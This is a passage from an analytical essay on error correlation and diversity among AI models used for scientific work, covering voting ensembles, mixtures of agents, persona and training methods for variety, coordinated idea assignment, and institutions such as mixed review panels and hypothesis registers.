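Majority votes among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But one very poor program accounts for more than half of the 387, and discarding it would have lowered the average to 173. Some groups of three failed on 419 inputs, probably because at least two members had the same circle error. None of the 11 accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex failed, so a user who knew which agent was best would not have needed a vote.

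Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, compared several ways of making programs differ. They had 12 models, none among the largest, solve 224 programming problems. They calculated how much a vote among three programs improved reliability, as a share of the improvement possible if the programs had failed independently.

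| What varied among the three programs | Gain captured if it was the same | Gain captured if it differed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | 27% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
| Style of prompt | 41% | 44% |

Mixing models helped most, but it still captured less than half of the possible gain. The share varied a lot between pairs of models, and the least correlated pair captured 59 percent, so particular combinations are worth testing.

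Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 faulty programs. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most contained the same basic mistake. Someone who compared only the failure patterns would have thought the programs were more independent than they were.

### Mixing models or resampling the best one

In a mixture of agents, several models each write an answer and another model combines the answers into one. *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach, using six different models, with combining six answers from the best model, a method called Self-MoA. A GPT-4-based judge preferred the combined answer to a reference answer 59.1 percent of the time with six different models and 65.7 percent of the time with Self-MoA.

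The six models differed widely in quality, with the best scoring 53.1 percent alone and the others between 25.4 and 43.9 percent. In more than 200 further experiments, Li and colleagues found that quality and variety both helped, but quality mattered more. A judge's preferences are weak evidence about truth, but resampling also did better on knowledge, code and mathematics questions with answer keys. However, this required knowing which model was best at each kind of question.

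A simple calculation shows why unequal models make poor voters. Suppose the best model answers 90 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly, two others answer 70 percent correctly, and their errors are fully independent. The vote differs from the best model's answer only when both of the others disagree with it. They correct it on 4.9 percent of questions and wrongly overrule it on 8.1 percent, so the vote is right only 86.8 percent of the time. In general, a vote of three beats the best model only if

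(odds that model 2 is right) × (odds that model 3 is right) > odds that the best model is right

The best model's odds of being right here are 9 to 1, so two partners as accurate as each other would each need odds of at least 3 to 1, or 75 percent accuracy. Correlated errors change this condition and usually reduce the gain from voting.

Mixing models did much better in Liu (2026), *LLMs as a Jury*. Qwen3-235B wrote 12 solutions to each of 30 competition mathematics problems. Liu compared the most common answer among the 12 with the one favoured by a panel of four models from different developers, including Qwen, that had each solved the problem separately. Qwen's most common answer was right on 11 problems and the panel's choice on 17, the maximum possible because only 17 problems had a correct solution among the 12. When Qwen scored its own solutions, it picked the right answer on nine.

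The table includes this and other comparisons of one model with a mixture. The rows use different measures, so figures can be compared only within a row.

| Test | One model | Mixture |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Li and colleagues, preferred answers | 65.7% | 59.1% |
| Manrique and colleagues, Colombian law | 90.5% | 84.3% |
| Nogueira and colleagues, best pair of models on programming | 98% | 97% |
| Liu, competition mathematics | 36.7% | 56.7% |
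| Liu, graduate-level science | 33.3% | 35.9% |

Part of the explanation is that competition mathematics problems have many possible wrong answers. Two models that both get a problem wrong will rarely give the same number, so even a few correct answers can win the vote. Models choose the same wrong answer more often on multiple-choice questions. All the models on Liu's panel did so on 3 percent of the science questions and 14 percent of the questions in a broad knowledge test, but on none of the 30 mathematics problems.

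The first three rows also use the best single model, while Liu's use Qwen. When the panel answered the mathematics problems directly, it got 70 percent right, so some of its members were probably stronger than Qwen, which may account for part of the 20-point gain. Liu also ran experiments with models of matched accuracy and attributes the advantage to less correlated errors. Errors had a correlation of 0.68 between repeated runs of one model and 0.47 between models from different families.

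*Quantifying Diversity of Thought* (2026) concludes that resampling helps when the main model is already strong, and that mixing helps when two models are about equally good and know different things. This fits both sets of results. *Where Do LLM Ensemble Gains Come From?* (2026) cites evidence that how answers are chosen can matter more than how varied they are. In the Colombian law test by Manrique and colleagues, at least one model was right nearly every time, but the vote couldn't identify which. A check that doesn't depend on a model's judgement might therefore help more than adding another model.

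A second model can also be useful when no vote is taken. The Airbus A310 ran two separately written programs to control part of its wings. If their outputs differed too much, the system disconnected itself and the crew used a backup. Researchers could similarly treat disagreement between models as a reason to check.

In the example with one model at 90 percent and two at 70, all three agree on 45 percent of questions, and the shared answer is right 98 percent of the time. On another 13 percent, both weaker models contradict the best one, which is then right only 62 percent of the time. A laboratory that could check one answer in eight could start with these disagreements. But this doesn't catch errors that all three models share, because their agreement gives the laboratory no reason to check.

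### Mixed models over several generations

Using different models may also help preserve knowledge when later models learn from model-written text. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) reports that diversity across models reduces the loss. How much it should help depends on why the knowledge is lost.

In the earlier example, a model that wrote a thousand documents had a 37 percent chance of never mentioning a rare finding. If two models each write a thousand, the chance that both leave it out is 14 percent. But one model that writes two thousand documents has the same 14 percent chance, so a second model protects against bad luck in sampling no better than more text from the first. A second model can help when the first reliably leaves something out, because more text from the first won't fix the omission, but a model with different tendencies might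 include the finding.

Measurements of current models are more encouraging than the theory of collapse might suggest. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) collected 1.7 million responses from 27 models on 155 topics and broke them into 70 million claims. The variety of claims had risen substantially over three years. But larger models gave less varied claims than smaller ones, which is a concern if scientists mostly choose the largest.

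### More variety from one model

Changing the prompt is much cheaper than changing the model, but it usually does less, as Nogueira and colleagues found with programs.

Giving each copy a different persona, meaning a character or area of expertise, worked somewhat better in Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*. On one test of school mathematics and one of school science, different personas raised the accuracy of majority votes by 0.8 to 6.3 percentage points. The reported percentages fit about 126 questions per test, so the tests were apparently small, and a gain of 6.3 points would be eight questions. Yang and colleagues also report that two varied agents could match or beat 16 identical ones. They used small models, which make more easily avoidable mistakes that a persona can fix.

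Giving a model a persona can remove an error that comes from how the model approaches a question. For example, a copy told to act as a statistician may check the sample size when an ordinary copy doesn't. A persona can't correct a false claim stored in the model's weights, but giving the model documents sometimes can. *What and Whose Knowledge?* found that letting models retrieve documents can also increase the variety of their claims.

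Developers could instead reward variety during training. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) introduces DARLING, a method that rewards a model for answers that are both good and different from each other. Models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters gave better and more varied answers when trained with DARLING than with standard reinforcement learning. Making a model's choices more random usually makes its answers more varied but worse, but DARLING improved both quality and variety over a range of randomness settings.

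Training for variety could correct some of the narrowing that post-training causes. If a model almost always suggests one hypothesis but could also produce five other good ones, this training would give a thousand users a mix of all six. It can't easily help with a hypothesis that the model never produces, because there is no example to reward. The tests used general chat prompts, so they don't show whether the extra variety would include useful scientific ideas.

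Another approach is to coordinate the suggestions that different scientists receive. In a pilot study for *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked a model to suggest one research direction for each of 24 AI researchers. Four received a near-duplicate of someone else's suggestion, all on estimating uncertainty in medical images. That is a fairly mild problem, but a model advising thousands of researchers would have many more chances to repeat itself.

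Their system, DivAlign, builds a profile of each researcher from a biography and up to 15 publications. It writes several possible directions for that person and has a language model score how well each one fits. It then assigns one direction at a time, choosing the researcher and direction with the highest value of

fit − λ × similarity to the closest direction already assigned

Here λ sets how heavily the system penalises repetition. If a researcher's favourite direction is too close to a colleague's, the system assigns another from that researcher's own list.

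For 95 AI researchers, combining better profiles, selection for fit and coordination across researchers lowered the average similarity between each suggestion and its nearest neighbour from 0.704 to 0.608. Better profiles and selection for fit alone lowered it to 0.663, so coordination accounted for a little over half of the improvement. Coordination also kept 99.9 percent of the fit score, but a language model gave those scores, and nobody tested whether the researchers would have wanted the suggestions or succeeded with them. If the model scores some kind of research too low, it will do so for all 95 people. Coordination also requires one service to keep a record of what it has suggested to everyone, which scientists with competing projects may not like.

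### Mixed panels and organised agents

Journals can require variety among reviewing models even if all authors use the same one. Torres describes MoltJournal, an experimental preprint server that Petter Törnberg of the University of Amsterdam launched for AI agents. The server draws review panels from different model families where possible. Agents earn the right to publish by reviewing other submissions, and the server records every submission, review and decision in a public log.

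Mixed panels of reviewer models should reduce errors that reviewers miss because they share the author's weights. The panels are inexpensive when reviews cost a few cents, but there is no evidence yet on how many more errors they catch. The earlier results on AI judges suggest that different models will still have many errors in common. The public log may be more valuable than the panels, because outsiders can use it to find out which combinations of models miss the same flaws.

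Separating the roles of author and reviewer is not enough. Torres also describes a protein-design team that divided its agents into a coordinator, an executor and a reviewer. Team member Yue Shen said a separate reviewer helped but didn't guarantee correct work, because the agents shared assumptions.

*A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) proposes rules for a much larger population of agents. Mavericks propose risky work, and followers extend promising results. Skeptics try to replicate or refute findings and never exchange messages with the agents whose work they check. Agents share results at periodic conferences, so different approaches have time to develop before everyone can see which one is ahead. Agents compete for computing time, and three AI judges separately score each proposal's method, value and boldness.

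Asaria and colleagues have tried the design with about ten thousand agents. One group reported a cheaper way to train language models. Another group, with no stake in the result, rebuilt the whole training pipeline instead of reusing the original one. Its baseline was quite different, and it found an advantage more than twice as large as the first group had. Other groups that tested the claim did not all agree. Re-running the first group's code would not have revealed this disagreement.

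The design targets errors of coordination, such as abandoning an approach too early. It does less to prevent errors that come from the model's weights, because a skeptic that runs on the same model as the author may find the same bad argument convincing. The boldness judge scored proposals about 12 points lower on a 100-point scale than the other two judges did. Asaria and colleagues don't yet know whether the proposals were timid or the judge was too harsh. If the judge was too harsh, the same mistake affected every proposal's score. They haven't yet compared their rules with unorganised agents, or with one central planner, using the same amount of computation.

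### A public register of hypotheses

Bisht and colleagues propose that AI systems register every hypothesis in a public database before testing it, as researchers already do for clinical trials. A research agent's software could register hypotheses automatically, so skipping this step would have to be deliberate.

Registering analyses in advance would mainly help against selective reporting. Suppose a laboratory uses 100 copies of a model to test 100 different false hypotheses, and each test has a 5 percent false-positive rate. About five of the tests will look like discoveries, and papers reporting only those five will mislead readers unless they can also see the 95 failures. Registration does nothing about a bug that all 100 copies share, because the registered plan can contain the bug.

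A register could also help with missing hypotheses, though only indirectly, because nobody can register an idea that no model has had. Researchers could compare the register with human work and see, for example, how rarely models predict that an effect is absent. Bisht and colleagues suggest using the record of failures to train later models, and rewarding those models for hypotheses that differ from those already in the register.

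They acknowledge that getting everyone to agree on a central register and comply with it would be hard. Another difficulty is that agents can write hypotheses with almost no effort. For this reason, one small call for proposals in the population of agents that Asaria and colleagues run drew close to a hundred responses. A laboratory could similarly register thousands of predictions, including opposite ones, and later point to whichever came true. The register would need to link each hypothesis to its test and count the ones that a laboratory never followed up.

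### Work for people

Bisht and colleagues want AI to act as a co-scientist for now, with people keeping at least one part of the process, such as choosing the problem, doing the experiments or interpreting the results. They cite a controlled study by Bianchi and colleagues in which people and AI working together produced the best scientific work, and quality fell under full automation.

Human judgement can catch errors that models share with each other but not with people, but it is slow and expensive, and it isn't always more varied. In the study of 28 researchers' ideas described earlier, the human ideas scored slightly lower on novelty than the agents' best methods. People who consult a model before choosing a problem may also bring its blind spots into the work reserved for them. Writing down their own ideas first would help.

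Some research should also be kept free of AI advice, even if people do it less well, to provide something to compare the models with. Bao and colleagues could show that models rarely propose null hypotheses only because they had human hypotheses for the same puzzles. If models had influenced all the human work too, the comparison might have shown no difference. A modest amount of separate work could be enough for this purpose, provided it covers many fields.

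### The case for one model

A scientist who gives up the best model for a weaker one for the sake of variety will usually make more mistakes, and a field that does so will publish more of them. When one model is clearly better than the others, using it everywhere can be more accurate than any simple vote among them.

Copies are also easier to correct. Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in their 27 programs and had to correct each one in its own program. If all 27 had been copies of the average program, there would have been fewer than two faults to find, and each correction would have worked for every copy. They could also have put the same testing effort into one program instead of 27. Similarly, a developer that corrects a statistical mistake in a research agent's model can improve the work of every laboratory that adopts the new version. By contrast, biologists have known about misidentified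 cells for decades, and each laboratory still has to test its own cells.

However, someone has to notice the fault before anyone can correct it. Knight and Leveson found faults by comparing each program with a 28th, written for an earlier experiment. Copies of one program would always have agreed, so comparing them would have revealed no faults. The ease of correction is therefore a reason to use one model for most of the work, but not a reason to use it to check itself.

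Uniformity also makes results easier to compare. If one team measures trading volume in dollars and another counts shares, their estimates can differ for reasons unrelated to the market. But Birge's standard values for physical constants helped spread a wrong value for the speed of light, so a field that standardises its methods needs some people to keep testing the standard.

### The limited supply of different models

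Only a few companies make leading models, and those models are more alike than one might expect. Liu's error correlations give a rough estimate of how much using different models can help. By the formula for the effective number, four runs of one model are equivalent to 1.3 independent sources, and one run from each of four families is equivalent to 1.7. Ten families would be equivalent to 1.9, and adding more could never raise the number above 2.1. More developers would therefore help only a little if they trained their models on the same text, in the same way, or on each other's answers.

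The gap between the best models and the rest further limits the supply of useful alternatives. If the best model is right 99 percent of the time, two other models with independent errors must each be right about 91 percent of the time before a majority vote of the three beats the best model alone. On the hardest research problems, a weaker model may not help at all. It may also look independent only because it makes many extra mistakes, as the open-weight judge did in an earlier comparison.

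Developers could increase the supply of diverse models by adapting one strong base model in several ways. This would be much cheaper than training a new model from scratch, and results from Bommasani and colleagues suggest that some adaptation methods would make the models' failures less alike. But the adapted models would all still lack whatever the base model never learned.

Individual laboratories have little reason to pay for any of this. A laboratory that uses the second-best model suffers from its extra mistakes, while everyone benefits from a more varied literature. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) argue that large numbers of research agents will need deliberate coordination to limit redundant work and keep projects diverse. They propose markets and institutions for scientific agents, in which even negative results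 could have a price. A funder could apply the same idea by paying for a second analysis with another developer's model, though the second analysis will often be worse than the first.
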